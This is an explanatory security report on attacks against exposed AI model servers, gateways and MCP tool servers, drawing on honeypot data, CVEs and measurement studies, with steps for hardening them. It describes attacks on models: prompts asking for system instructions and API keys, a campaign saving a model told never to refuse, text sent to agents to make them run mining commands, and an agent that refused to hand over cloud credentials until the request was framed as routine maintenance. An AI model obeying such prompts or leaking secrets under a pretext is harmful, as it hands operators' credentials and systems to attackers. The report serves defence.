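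Sysdig observed a similar tool in June 2026, while its developer was still building it. The tool used an open Ollama server to identify a target's software, choose a vulnerability and write an attack. It requested at least seven models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Ollama does not run. Clark infers that the developer had replaced a paid service with a free server. All the targets were practice systems on private networks. Clark leaves open whether the tool had a legitimate purpose, but using the server without permission was illegal either way.

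In March 2026, someone tried to use one of Zenity Labs' Ollama decoys against a real French auction site, sending it the instructions for Strix, an autonomous security-testing tool. Repeated commands to retry suggest that a person was supervising. Another visitor sent the definitions of 150 attack tools but named no target.

An open endpoint gives attackers some anonymity, mainly from model providers. They don't need their own account, so there is no payment record and no account of theirs to ban. If they work through the firm's gateway, the provider sees the abuse coming from the firm's account and may suspend it. The attack's network traffic still comes from wherever the attacker's tools run. To send it from the firm's server, the attacker would also need to run code there or use a function that sends requests to other machines.

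Every request contains the full instructions, so this misuse would be easy to recognise in the server's logs. But Clark points out that the owner of a forgotten server does not read those logs, and at most notices that the machine is unusually busy.

### Reading prompts and stored data

Cohen and Fogel warn that attackers can read conversation history, customer information and source code through compromised endpoints. The ability to generate text through an endpoint does not by itself give an attacker this access. For example, if an inference server keeps no memory between calls, a stranger who sends it a prompt cannot retrieve earlier conversations from it.

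The stranger can extract data if something behind the endpoint supplies it to the model. A customer-service chatbot, for example, may attach hidden instructions to every question or search internal documents for the answer. Some of Vectoral's visitors asked the model to repeat its instructions, and one asked for internal hostnames and API keys. Such requests can only reveal what the application has put into the prompt or what its tools can look up. Developers should therefore keep passwords and keys out of prompts.

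Management operations can reveal more. Ollama, for example, returns a model's stored settings on request, which can include instructions its owner wrote. Conversations are more likely to be in a gateway's logs or the application's database. To read them, an attacker needs access to those records or enough control of the machine to watch its traffic.

Many attackers ignore the model and look for files published by mistake. Vectoral's decoys received requests for configuration files, backups and cloud credentials from 1,362 addresses, and attempts to use a model from 630. These searches work against any web server that accidentally exposes its configuration, whether or not it runs AI.

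### Copying, deleting and replacing models

Ollama requires no more of a login to create, copy, delete or download models than to generate text. Its copy operation only makes a duplicate on the same server, so to steal the weights, an attacker would have to get the server to upload them elsewhere or read the files through some other weakness. Stealing them gains the attacker nothing if the model is free to download, but a model that the firm has trained further on its own contracts may be valuable and may reveal some of their contents. Deleting that model would also do lasting damage if the firm has no backup.

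Replacing a model is more dangerous than deleting it, because the application may continue to work. Suppose the firm's assistant requests a model named "contracts". An intruder deletes that model and creates another with the same name. The application still sends its questions, but the intruder's model now answers them. If an answer contains a tool call, the application passes it to the tool server, so someone who can only manage models may be able to act with the application's privileges.

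Vectoral's decoys recorded attempts to replace the model being served. Lenhard warns that an attacker who controls the responses could compromise users' machines through altered tool calls. Tampering with models and administrative functions accounted for 0.7% of requests, or about 3,000, from 342 addresses. About 40 requests tried to create a model from one of the server's own system files, apparently to test whether the server would read it. One campaign tried to save a model with instructions never to refuse a request.

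The download operation also lets a caller make the server contact an address the caller supplies. Three of Vectoral's visitors tried to use it to scan the internal network, which they could not reach directly. GreyNoise saw a related campaign, from 62 addresses in 27 countries, that tried to make its decoys connect to outside machines. It thought the senders were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, because they confirmed their results with a standard testing service. Blocking the server's outbound connections, except to the registries it needs, prevents both uses.

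### A foothold on the host

An attacker who can execute code can read files, copy the keys in a program's memory and install software. A model endpoint does not normally allow code execution, so the attacker needs a flaw in the serving software or a feature that runs commands.

LiteLLM has had such a feature, which lets an administrator test the connection to a new tool server before saving its settings. For some tool servers, the test starts a program named in the request, so a caller who can reach this function can name a different program. Three sources, about one in 800, sent InferD 601 such requests, each carrying code to steal credentials. These made up 2.5% of all the requests InferD received.

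Hammouchi and Lenzini analysed the code without running it. It was written to search the server's running programs for about 80 named settings, such as the keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud. It would then read configuration files, obtain the temporary credentials that cloud companies give their machines, and use these to open stores of further secrets. A longer version that appeared three days later could also search Microsoft's cloud and Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, so somebody was evidently still developing the code.

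The code was designed to put what it found into the normal reply to the connection test, so a firm that monitors only for unusual outbound connections would miss the theft. It would have a better chance of noticing the gateway starting a command shell, which Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* recommends watching for.

Wiz's decoys recorded attacks on the same LiteLLM function. Wiz identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-42271, which has been in the KEV catalogue since June 2026. These attackers installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner. In other sessions, attackers read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory because it was not in a file on disk. Some also tried the default key. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, also describes attacks on exposed AI systems that included exploiting LiteLLM gateways,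 stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency.

Attackers can sometimes get code execution through text generation alone. If the program behind the endpoint is an agent with a tool for running commands, an attacker can send it text that leads it to use the tool. Wiz saw this on decoys running several agent frameworks. The attackers first made the agent contact an address they controlled to confirm that commands worked, and successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner. Wiz did not capture the attackers' wording and inferred the method from the commands the agents ran. Sekoia saw a similar attacker steal credentials from a decoy running Flowise, a program for building agents, and try to misuse the decoy's agent.

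The value of a foothold depends on what the machine stores and where it can connect. The example firm's single server runs Ollama and also holds the gateway's three provider keys and the tool server's database password.

### What a single decoy cannot show

| Source | Period | Recorded | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | Eight weeks, May–July 2026 | 24,192 requests | One server |
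| Markovic, on Symantec's decoy | Until October 2026 | More than 127,000 requests | Mostly reconnaissance |
| Cohen and Fogel | About 40 days, December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 sessions | Several attackers together |
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | Two addresses sent 88% |
| Lenhard | Four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 requests | 14 decoys |

These totals do not show whether attacks are increasing. The decoys imitated different products, ran for different lengths of time and counted different things. A session may contain several requests, and a few busy machines can account for most of a total. One client, for example, sent Vectoral the same arithmetic question 6,408 times.

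The type of decoy also affects which attacks it receives. Probes for tool servers made up 1.4% of requests at Vectoral's decoys, compared with 60% of traffic at Pillar's in late January. The researcher with the Raspberry Pi saw no attempts to run code, but Hammouchi and Lenzini saw some, as did Wiz. Kaspersky's editors suspect that the Raspberry Pi's logging missed some attempts. Another possible reason is that the Raspberry Pi did not imitate LiteLLM.

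Decoys that return stored answers probably miss the most careful attackers, who can recognise them and leave. The InferD decoy received no attack that used tools over several steps, and nobody used its planted credentials. Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute this partly to the decoy's design and decline to generalise from one server. A log also cannot establish motive, because a criminal and a researcher may send the same request.

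Independent groups agree that strangers find an open endpoint within hours, that some use its model for their own work, including attacks on others, and that attackers target LiteLLM's connection test. This agreement makes these findings more reliable than the others. But none of these studies can be used to estimate what proportion of real servers suffer each kind of misuse. That would require records from the owners of ordinary servers, including those who have never noticed an attack.

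## Requiring authentication on model servers and gateways

The example firm's Ollama server and LiteLLM gateway accept requests from anyone who can connect. The firm can limit which machines can connect, require callers to authenticate, or do both. Doing both is safer because a single mistake, such as deleting a firewall rule, would not let strangers use the model.

### Ways to restrict access

| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
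|---|---|---|
| Local-only binding | Programs on the same machine | Every program on that machine can call |
| Private network | Staff and servers in several places | Everyone on the network can call |
| Authenticating reverse proxy | Servers with no login of their own | Useless if callers can go around it |
| API keys | Applications | Anyone who copies a key can use it |
| Short-lived tokens | Staff, and large numbers of programs | Needs a service to issue them |
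| Mutual TLS | Programs on different machines | Somebody has to issue and renew certificates |

Local-only binding is the best choice when every caller runs on the same machine as the server, because there is no password to steal. An administrator elsewhere can still connect through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that forwards a port after the usual login to the machine. Ray's `ray dashboard` command opens such a tunnel. A private network, usually a VPN, limits access to a group of machines and encrypts the traffic between them. On its own, it gives an infected laptop on the network the same access as any other member.

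An authenticating reverse proxy is a web server that checks a login or key and forwards only the requests that pass. It can give Ollama the check it lacks, as long as nobody can reach Ollama except through the proxy. The proxy should also remove the caller's credential before forwarding the request, unless the model server needs it. Cloudera's *Behavioral changes*, the release notes for an AI platform, describes a fix of this kind. The platform used to pass users' login tokens to model endpoints, so an intruder who took over an endpoint could have collected them.

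An API key is simpler, and nearly every client program supports it. But the caller sends the key with every request, so anyone who can read the traffic can copy it. Ray's token has the same weakness over plain HTTP. Keys therefore need TLS (the encryption behind HTTPS) or an encrypted tunnel.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen copy can be used. An identity service checks the caller's login and issues a signed token that states who the caller is and when the token expires. The server checks the signature and the expiry time. TorchServe, a model server that its developers no longer maintain, has a simpler version. According to PyTorch, TorchServe's keys expire after 60 minutes by default, and there are separate keys for running models and for adding and removing them.

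Optional authentication features can have flaws of their own. LiteLLM can be configured to accept signed tokens, and two of its executives, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), reported a critical authentication bypass that affected only gateways with that feature turned on. Version 1.83.0 fixed the flaw.

In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client does too, using a private key that never leaves its machine, so the request contains no secret to copy. Mutual TLS suits a gateway that calls an inference server on another machine, but it suits staff laptops less well because each one needs a certificate that somebody has to renew.

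### Issuing, storing and revoking keys

A key must be random. A key made of "sk-" and four digits has only 10,000 possible values, and an attacker making ten attempts a second can try them all in 17 minutes. The command `openssl rand -hex 32` produces 256 random bits. Guessing even a 128-bit key at a million attempts a second would take about 5 × 10²⁴ years on average.

Each application should have its own key, limited to the models it uses. If two applications share a key, administrators cannot tell from the gateway's log which one caused a jump in spending, and revoking the key cuts off both. No application should contain the administrator's key.

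Keys do not belong in source code or on a command line, where other users of the machine may see them. It is better to keep them in a secrets manager or in a file that only the service's own account can read. Ray recommends a file over an environment variable because other code can read the variable.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that LiteLLM's provider keys are in plain text if the operator puts them in the configuration file or the environment. LiteLLM encrypts the copies in its database, but the key that decrypts them is normally on the same host. The encryption therefore protects the provider keys if someone steals a database backup, but not if an intruder controls the gateway.

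Keys can leak through logs, which are easy to overlook. LiteLLM (2026) describes a March 2026 fault that copied callers' keys in plain text into spending logs and monitoring data when certain custom filters were in use. Anyone who could read those records could have used the keys.

Rotating a key means replacing it, which limits how long an unnoticed copy stays useful. The administrator creates a new key, gives it to the application, checks the log to make sure nothing still uses the old key, and then revokes it. With Ray's shared token, the old and new tokens cannot both work at once, so the operator has to restart the cluster with a new token and update every client.

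A leaked key works until the service is set to refuse it, even if the file that exposed it is deleted. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that in May 2026 LiteLLM's developers accidentally published the master key for an internal tool for running AI agents. They noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used it to obtain a token that gave control of all of LiteLLM's code repositories, and then published a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials. That version was available for about two hours, and Wiz counted roughly 49,000 downloads.

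SOCRadar traces an earlier compromise of LiteLLM, in March, to a credential that somebody had rotated but not fully revoked. After replacing a key, an administrator should try the old one and confirm that the service rejects it.

### Rate and spending limits

A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens a key can use per minute, and a spending limit caps the charges on that key. Both limit the damage when somebody steals a key.

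Suppose the example firm has 50 employees who each ask the assistant 20 questions a day, and each question takes four requests. That makes 4,000 requests a day, or about eight a minute during working hours. A limit of 60 requests a minute leaves room for busy periods, but the thief in the earlier cost example sent only seven a minute and would never reach the limit.

A spending limit works better here. If an average request has 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, it costs three cents at the prices in that example, and the assistant costs $120 a day. The firm might set a daily limit of $200. A thief who starts at midnight and spends at a rate of $1,000 a day would reach the limit before 5 a.m. and lock staff out, so the firm also needs an alert set well below the limit.

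The firm should set spending limits both in the gateway and at each provider. A thief who copies the provider keys bypasses the gateway, and someone with the master key can raise its limits. The gateway's cost figures can also be wrong, and its limits cannot stop spending it does not record. In January 2026, according to LiteLLM, a malformed entry in its price list stopped older versions from tracking the cost of newer models for about 20 minutes.

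Spending alerts catch faults as well as theft. In July 2026, a LiteLLM update stopped some requests to Anthropic's models from reusing cached input, and the daily costs of affected teams doubled or tripled. The answers stayed correct, so the fault was visible only in the caching figures and the bill.

### LiteLLM's master key

LiteLLM's master key is the administrator's credential, and setting it also turns on authentication, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026). Before version 1.82.0, a gateway without a master key gave every caller full administrative rights. Many operators who did set one copied sk-1234, the example in LiteLLM's setup guide.

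An administrator can use the gateway to obtain the provider keys and, in Wiz's tests, credentials for the cloud account it ran in. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports how many exposed gateways gave strangers that role. Wiz tested 3,074 of them in February 2026, and 9.6% accepted the example key or required none. According to The Hacker News, the total was 294:

- 191 (6.2% of the sample) had no master key
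- 103 (3.4%) had kept the example key

About two-thirds of the open gateways therefore had no login check. The percentages are from February and cover only gateways that Wiz could find on the internet, not all LiteLLM installations, many of which are behind firewalls. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) said in September that nearly one in ten "still" accepted the key, but Wiz had published no newer rate.

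Wiz ran a second scan in August and found more than 85,000 apparent gateways, 28 times as many as in the first. It believes most were honeypots or test systems. A honeypot may accept sk-1234 on purpose, so the percentage of gateways accepting it in this scan would reflect decoys more than real firms. Censys's count of LiteLLM addresses only about doubled in the nine months to July, which also makes a 28-fold rise in real gateways implausible.

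Attackers have tried the example key, sk-1234. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes 2,721 requests that the lab's decoys received from 21 addresses between 7 April and 1 June 2026. All but 17 went to a function for testing the connection to a model. The captured request presented sk-1234 and tried to make the gateway send its master key to the attackers' server. Zenity Labs repeated the request against a real gateway. It worked if the master key was sk-1234, and if no master key was set, it worked with a random key or none.

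The request was probably more useful as a test than as a theft, since sk-1234 works only on gateways that have no master key or one the attacker already knows. A message arriving at the attackers' server would show them which gateways they had got into, and they could then use the same method to take the provider keys.

Zenity Labs attributes the requests to a single automated tool, so they do not represent thousands of attackers. Most of the addresses behind this campaign sent exactly 159 requests, and two sent 106 and 53. These are all multiples of 53, which supports Zenity Labs' view.

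In Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server*, most of the attack traffic recorded on decoy servers used either no key or a well-known default. A random master key would have stopped those requests on a real gateway. This traffic can't be used to estimate how often attackers use keys stolen from real firms, because those keys would be for the firms' own gateways, not the decoys.

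An administrator can check a gateway by asking for its list of models three times:

| No key | Invented key | sk-1234 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | No master key |
| Refused | Refused | Accepted | The example key is still in place |
| Refused | Refused | Refused | Authentication is on, with a different master key |

The last result does not prove that the master key is strong, only that it is not this example.

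### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it lets callers in when a check is missing or broken, and fails closed if it refuses them. LiteLLM failed open when it had no master key. Requests still worked, so the person installing it had no reason to notice the omission. If the gateway had refused every request, the installer would have discovered the missing key in the first test.

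LiteLLM 1.82.0, released in February 2026, stopped treating every caller as an administrator when no master key was set. This limits what strangers can do but may not keep them out. Zenity Labs, writing after that release, still warns that LiteLLM accepts any token if it has no master key, although the replay it describes used the older version 1.74.0. Operators should therefore test their own gateways. The update also does not protect anyone who kept sk-1234 as the master key, because LiteLLM gives administrator access to any caller who uses it. Changing the key fixes this on any version.

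Authentication can also fail open because of faulty code. One flaw in LiteLLM caused the part that connects to tool servers to accept tokens that had failed the check.

Failing closed can stop legitimate work. On 23 February 2026, LiteLLM gateways that had reloaded their price list refused requests for a new Anthropic model for about three hours, even from keys that covered all Anthropic models. The fault blocked paying users but gave no one unauthorized access.

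Ray is stricter about tokens from version 2.61, according to its development documentation. A machine with a missing or wrong token cannot join a protected cluster, and a machine that uses a token cannot join an open one. A developer who expects a protected cluster therefore gets an error instead of unknowingly sending work to an open cluster.

### Securing the example firm's server and gateway

The chat application, the gateway and Ollama all run on one machine, so nobody outside needs to reach ports 4000 and 11434. The firm should work in this order:

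1. **Close both ports to the outside.** If the gateway runs directly on the machine, the administrator republishes Ollama's port on 127.0.0.1 and makes the gateway listen there too. If the gateway is in a container, the two containers can share a private Docker network, and Ollama's port needs no publishing at all.
2. **Set a random master key** and restart the gateway. The key goes into the firm's secrets manager.
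3. **Create a separate key for the chat application.** It covers only the models the assistant uses, with limits of 60 requests a minute and $200 a day.
4. **Look for changes that strangers made.** While the gateway was open, a visitor could have created a key or added a model that would survive the restart. The administrator deletes any that nobody recognises.
5. **Replace the three provider keys** and revoke the old ones. Doing this before closing the gateway would expose the new keys as well. The providers' usage records may show requests that the assistant did not make.
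6. **Test the result.** From a mobile phone, connections to both ports should fail. On the server, the gateway should refuse a request with no key, an invented key or sk-1234. The application's key should work for its own models and fail for others.

Ollama still has no login, so any program on the server can use it, including the tool server, which is still open to strangers. If the firm later moves Ollama to another machine, it should put an authenticating proxy or mutual TLS between the gateway and Ollama.

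### ShadowRay and the dispute over insecure defaults

The software made it easy for the firm to make these mistakes. Under LiteLLM's security policy, as quoted by The Hacker News, attacks that depend on a set-up mistake, such as a missing master key, are "explicitly not in scope". The policy therefore doesn't count it as a vulnerability when a gateway is open to the whole internet because its owner forgot a setting.

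Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, defended a similar position in more detail. In November 2023, researchers published five CVEs in Ray. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) said that four had fixes. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, covered Ray's lack of authentication, which Anyscale did not consider a vulnerability or even a bug.

Anyscale argued that anyone who can send requests to a cluster is already inside its security boundary and is allowed to run code there, so the missing login gives them no extra power. It also feared that a login would create a "facade of security" and lead operators to neglect isolation, but promised to add one as an extra layer.

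In March 2024, the security company Oligo disclosed a campaign it called ShadowRay. Attackers had submitted jobs to thousands of exposed Ray servers, using them to mine cryptocurrency and steal secrets. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by a different group. The group got in through Ray's job service and used Ray's scheduler to spread to every machine in a cluster. Both features worked as designed, so the attackers didn't need a programming error. They used only about 60% of the processors so that owners would be less likely to notice.

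Lumelsky and Elbaz also report that the number of exposed Ray servers rose from a few thousand to more than 200,000. These figures are uncertain, because their article also gives the total as 230,000 and calls the rise tenfold, which would mean about 20,000 servers at the start. Some of the servers are honeypots, and the article does not say how many the second campaign compromised.

The official vulnerability records reflect the disagreement. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* gives Ray's missing login a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and marks it as disputed. Because no Ray release counts as the fix, a firm that relies on version numbers to find vulnerable software cannot clear the warning by updating. The later CVE was for leaving Ray's new login off by default. According to the US National Vulnerability Database, the security company VulnCheck published it on 26 November 2025 and withdrew it on 2 December,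 after the CVE programme decided that it was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model. The programme also said that it conflicted with the 2023 entry, which still stands.

Critics say documentation is not enough. Lumelsky and Elbaz argue that Ray's developers assumed users would secure their own clusters, which let attackers exploit the same weakness again. In eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, Neil Carpenter of the security company Orca says that a service without a login could at least block connections from outside its immediate network by default. The practical argument for a secure default is that a developer sets it once, while thousands of operators would each have to read the warning and act on it.

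Safer defaults are feasible, and some other software already has them. TorchServe requires its keys unless the operator disables them, according to PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API*. Version 3.0 of Red Hat's AI platform automatically applies network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster that customers create.

The maintainers are right that a login does not make Ray safe to put on the internet, because anyone who obtains the shared token can run any code on the cluster. Changing the default also breaks existing installations. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, gives easier migration as the reason for not requiring tokens everywhere at once. It is also reasonable for a project to treat a report about one firm's firewall differently from a report about its own code.

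But the "facade" argument shows only that operators need isolation as well as a login, not that they are safer without a login. The clusters that ShadowRay hit had neither isolation nor a login. LiteLLM's position is harder to defend, because its own guide supplied the key that attackers try. On 9 September 2026 the guide still used sk-1234, with a comment that operators should replace it before real use. If LiteLLM generated a random key on first start, as Ray now does for local clusters, operators would not have to replace the key themselves.

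Ray's developers have since largely adopted the critics' solution, but slowly. The first release with token authentication came in November 2025, nearly two years after Anyscale promised it, and tokens became the default for local clusters almost a year later. Once version 2.61 extends that default to all clusters, Ray's cluster launcher will distribute the token automatically, but operators who start each machine by hand will have to copy it themselves.

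After that release, anyone who wants to run an open cluster will have to disable authentication on every machine. Ray will then log a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it. Operators can already set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`, which prevents them from starting a cluster by hand until a token exists.

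## Requiring authentication on servers that give models tools

Strangers can no longer reach the example firm's Ollama server or gateway, but its tool server still accepts any caller. That server logs in to the customer database with its own password, so the database cannot distinguish an intruder's requests from the chat application's.

### What an open tool server gives away

A tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) sends a list of its tools to each client, meaning any program that connects to it, such as a chat application or a coding assistant. If the server does not require authentication, a stranger can gain access to whatever the server's own credentials unlock, rather than just the text that an open model endpoint would return.

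Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes one server that returned a named person's retirement-account balance without a login, and another that let any caller run queries on every database connected to a business-reporting platform. Other servers listed tools for changing or deleting customer records and user accounts. Wiz did not try these tools, to avoid doing damage, so it cannot confirm that all of them worked.

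The most serious cases involved tools that run commands or fetch any address the caller supplies. Cloud machines can get temporary credentials from an internal address, and a small number of servers passed these credentials on to Wiz. Some tools were agents with access to a command shell. One agent refused a direct request for the credentials but returned them when Wiz described the task as routine maintenance. Operators therefore cannot rely on a model's refusals instead of requiring a login.

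These servers are also easy for attackers to use. Attackers can read the list of tools to learn what a server can do, and they can use a single program to connect to every MCP server. The owner may not notice, because the database receives a normal request from its usual account and records no failed login.

Some servers are open on purpose. One that only looks up public weather forecasts has little to protect.

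### From no authentication to optional OAuth

MCP's first version left authentication to developers. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, lists the changes since then:

| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules on authentication |
| March 2025 | Adds rules based on OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting access |
| June 2025 | Requires clients to state which server a token is for |
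| November 2025 | Recommends identifying clients by a web address |
| July 2026 | Discourages clients from registering themselves and tightens a check on login replies |

None of these versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires a server to have a login. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as mandatory for network connections from March 2025, but *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the current specification, calls authorisation optional. If a server that clients reach over the web supports authorisation, it "should" follow the OAuth rules, which is weaker than "must" in a technical standard. A tool server that the client starts on the same computer should instead take its credentials from that computer's settings.

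A server that supports the latest version may therefore still be unprotected. The strict rules, such as checking that a token was issued for that server, apply only if the operator chooses to use OAuth.

### An OAuth connection step by step

OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without telling it the password. An authorisation server logs the person in and issues a token, which the program then shows to the tool server. Suppose the example firm wants its sales staff to use the contracts tool server from AI programs on their laptops, with the firm's existing login service as the authorisation server. The connection has five steps:

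1. **Discovery.** The client sends the tool server a request without a token. The server replies with status code 401 and the address of a document that identifies its authorisation server. The client fetches that document, then gets the addresses for logging in and requesting tokens from the authorisation server.
2. **Client registration.** The authorisation server needs to know which program is asking and its redirect address, where the user's browser should go after login. The firm can enter these details in advance, the client can publish them on the web, or the client can register itself.
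3. **User consent.** The client generates a random secret and opens the login page in a browser. Its request includes a hash of the secret, a value that does not reveal the secret itself. It also includes the redirect address, the permissions the client wants and the address of the tool server. The employee logs in and approves. The authorisation server then sends the browser to the redirect address with a single-use code.
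4. **Token issue.** The client sends the code and the original secret to the authorisation server, which hashes the secret and compares the result with the earlier hash. If they match, it issues a token for the contracts server. This comparison is called PKCE, and it stops somebody who has intercepted only the code from using it.
5. **Token check.** The client sends the token with every request. The tool server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and was meant for this server. It should reply with 401 to an invalid token and 403 to a valid one that lacks the necessary permission.

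According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the discovery document saves the client from guessing where to log in, which also makes it harder to trick the client into using the wrong authorisation server. To guard against the same trick, the client must compare the authorisation server's name in the login reply, if there is one, with the name it recorded earlier. Authorisation servers currently "should" include their name but don't have to, though the specification's developers expect to make it compulsory.

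### When any client can register itself

Self-registration (Dynamic Client Registration) lets a new AI program connect without an administrator's help. It also lets an attacker register a program under a familiar name, with a redirect address on the attacker's website.

The attacker then sends an employee a link to the firm's real login page. If the employee logs in and approves, the authorisation server sends the code to the attacker's site. PKCE does not help here, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can then use the contracts server as that employee.

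Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a redirect address to match the registered one exactly, and to either use HTTPS or point to the user's own computer. The attacker's website can meet both conditions. The consent page is the employee's last chance to notice the attack, and it helps only if it shows where the authorization code will go.

Under the specification, the preferred method is now for clients to publish their details. The client's ID is the web address of a document that lists its name and redirect addresses, and the authorisation server fetches this document before showing the consent page. An attacker can publish a document too, but not on another company's domain. As Parecki (2025) puts it, a user who trusts the domain can trust the client. The method works less well for programs on a laptop, because their redirect addresses point to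 the laptop itself and another program there could pretend to be the real client.

Registering clients in advance avoids most of this risk and suits a firm that knows which programs its staff use. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) puts this option first when it is available. It ranks self-registration below the use of published client details and keeps it for compatibility. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires at least twelve months between discouraging a feature and removing it, so self-registration will stay in the specification until at least late July 2027.

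A tool server that logs in to another service for its users often uses the same client ID there for everybody, which creates a further risk. If the other service has a record of an employee approving this ID, it may skip its consent page, and an attacker's newly registered client could use that approval. The specification therefore requires such a tool server to ask for the user's consent separately for each client that registered itself.

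### When a server accepts another server's token

Suppose an outside company runs a lunch-ordering tool server that also uses the firm's login service. When an employee connects, the lunch server receives a genuine, unexpired token for that employee. If the contracts server checks only that a token is genuine and unexpired, anyone who controls the lunch server can use the employee's token to read contracts in the employee's name.

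Checking whom the token is for prevents this, but all three programs have to support the check. The client has to include the tool server's address when it starts the login and when it requests the token. The authorisation server has to record that address in the token, which not all of them can do. The tool server then has to compare the address with its own. If it cannot confirm that it is the intended recipient, it must reject the token.

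The specification also forbids a tool server from forwarding its caller's token to another service. If the contracts server needs to call a billing system, it must get a separate token for that system. Otherwise the billing system would have the same flaw, because it would have to accept tokens meant for the contracts server.

### What the 2026 measurement found

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure how real servers handle authentication. They searched FOFA and Shodan for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses after removing duplicates. They sent each one an opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

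| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that the researchers later examined were tests or demonstrations and did not seem to hold sensitive data, so the total of 3,233 open servers overstates the number of data leaks. But one was a company's internal customer system, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

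The researchers then looked for flaws in the OAuth servers. Their method required a client to register itself, because setting up each client by hand would have taken too long. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised self-registration. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to need no login, 573 that they could not test and 7 that behaved abnormally:

1,118 − 387 − 32 − 573 − 7 = 119

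Of the 573 untestable servers, 316 were behind strict company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run properly, and 50 did not actually offer registration.

For the remaining 119, the researchers logged in with their own accounts and recorded the traffic. They also altered some requests, for example by removing the PKCE hash, to see whether the server would still accept them. They confirmed each suspected flaw by hand and did not use the tokens to access real users' data.

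| Flaw | Servers | Share of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Lets a stranger register any redirect address | 114 | 95.8% |
| Accepts a login without PKCE or with a weakened form | 81 | 68.1% |
| Does not show the redirect address on the consent page | 72 | 60.5% |
| Accepts a redirect address that does not match the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
| Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 | 10.1% |
| Uses PKCE with the client but not with the service behind it | 12 | 10.1% |
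| Lets an attacker change where a login through another service ends | 7 | 5.9% |
| Accepts the same code twice | 6 | 5.0% |
| Omits the random value that links a login to its reply, or uses a predictable one | 3 | 2.5% |

Every server had at least one flaw, and 115 (96.6%) had at least one of the two registration flaws. Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws in total, but their counts for the nine types add up to 335. They do not explain the difference, which is too small to change the overall findings.

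Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over an account. One tool server for managing software projects and databases stored the final redirect address in a value that passed through the user's browser. An attacker could change that address in a link, and the server would then send the user's login code to the attacker. The researchers obtained nine CVEs, seven of them for open registration.

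In another case, a server accepted an attacker's redirect address and also allowed logins without PKCE. The redirect flaw alone would probably have been enough to steal a usable code, because an attacker who writes the login request can include a hash of a secret they chose. Zhou and colleagues, however, attribute the stolen code's usability to the missing PKCE. PKCE matters more when somebody intercepts a login that the employee's own client started. The authorisation server has to enforce it, because an attacker can leave it out.

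### Whether the result applies to other servers

All 119 tested servers had a flaw, but this does not show that all OAuth servers do. The tested servers are only 4.9% of the 2,428 and were not chosen at random. The researchers chose servers that let strangers register, so it is unsurprising that nearly all had registration flaws. They also had to leave out servers behind company access controls, which were probably better protected. Another 1,310 OAuth servers did not advertise self-registration, so a stranger may have no way to register a malicious redirect address there.

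The PKCE and consent-page results depend less directly on how the researchers chose the servers. They suggest that developers often get a login working without adding all the checks that make it safe, but the percentages apply only to this group of servers. The study also did not test how often servers accept tokens meant for other servers.

Most of these OAuth attacks require somebody to follow a link and approve a request, but an attacker needs nobody's help to use a server that has no login. An administrator who finds both problems should close the open server first.

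### Other counts of exposed tool servers

Two other studies give different shares of servers that list their tools to anyone:

| Source | Servers found | Listed tools without a login | Tried the tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 41% | On a small sample |
| Censys | 12,520 | 91% | No |
| Wiz | No total given | About 70% | Yes, but none that change data |

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted MCP services at 8,758 addresses on 28 April 2026, four days after the company began scanning for them. Of these services, 11,379 listed at least one tool. By 6 May the total had passed 21,000. Most of that increase probably came from the new scanner finding servers that were already online.

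Censys's 91% is higher than Zhou and colleagues' 41%, probably because its scanner mostly recorded servers that responded without a login. Zhou and colleagues also counted servers that required one. The two studies also used different search tools, and Censys could count several services at one address.

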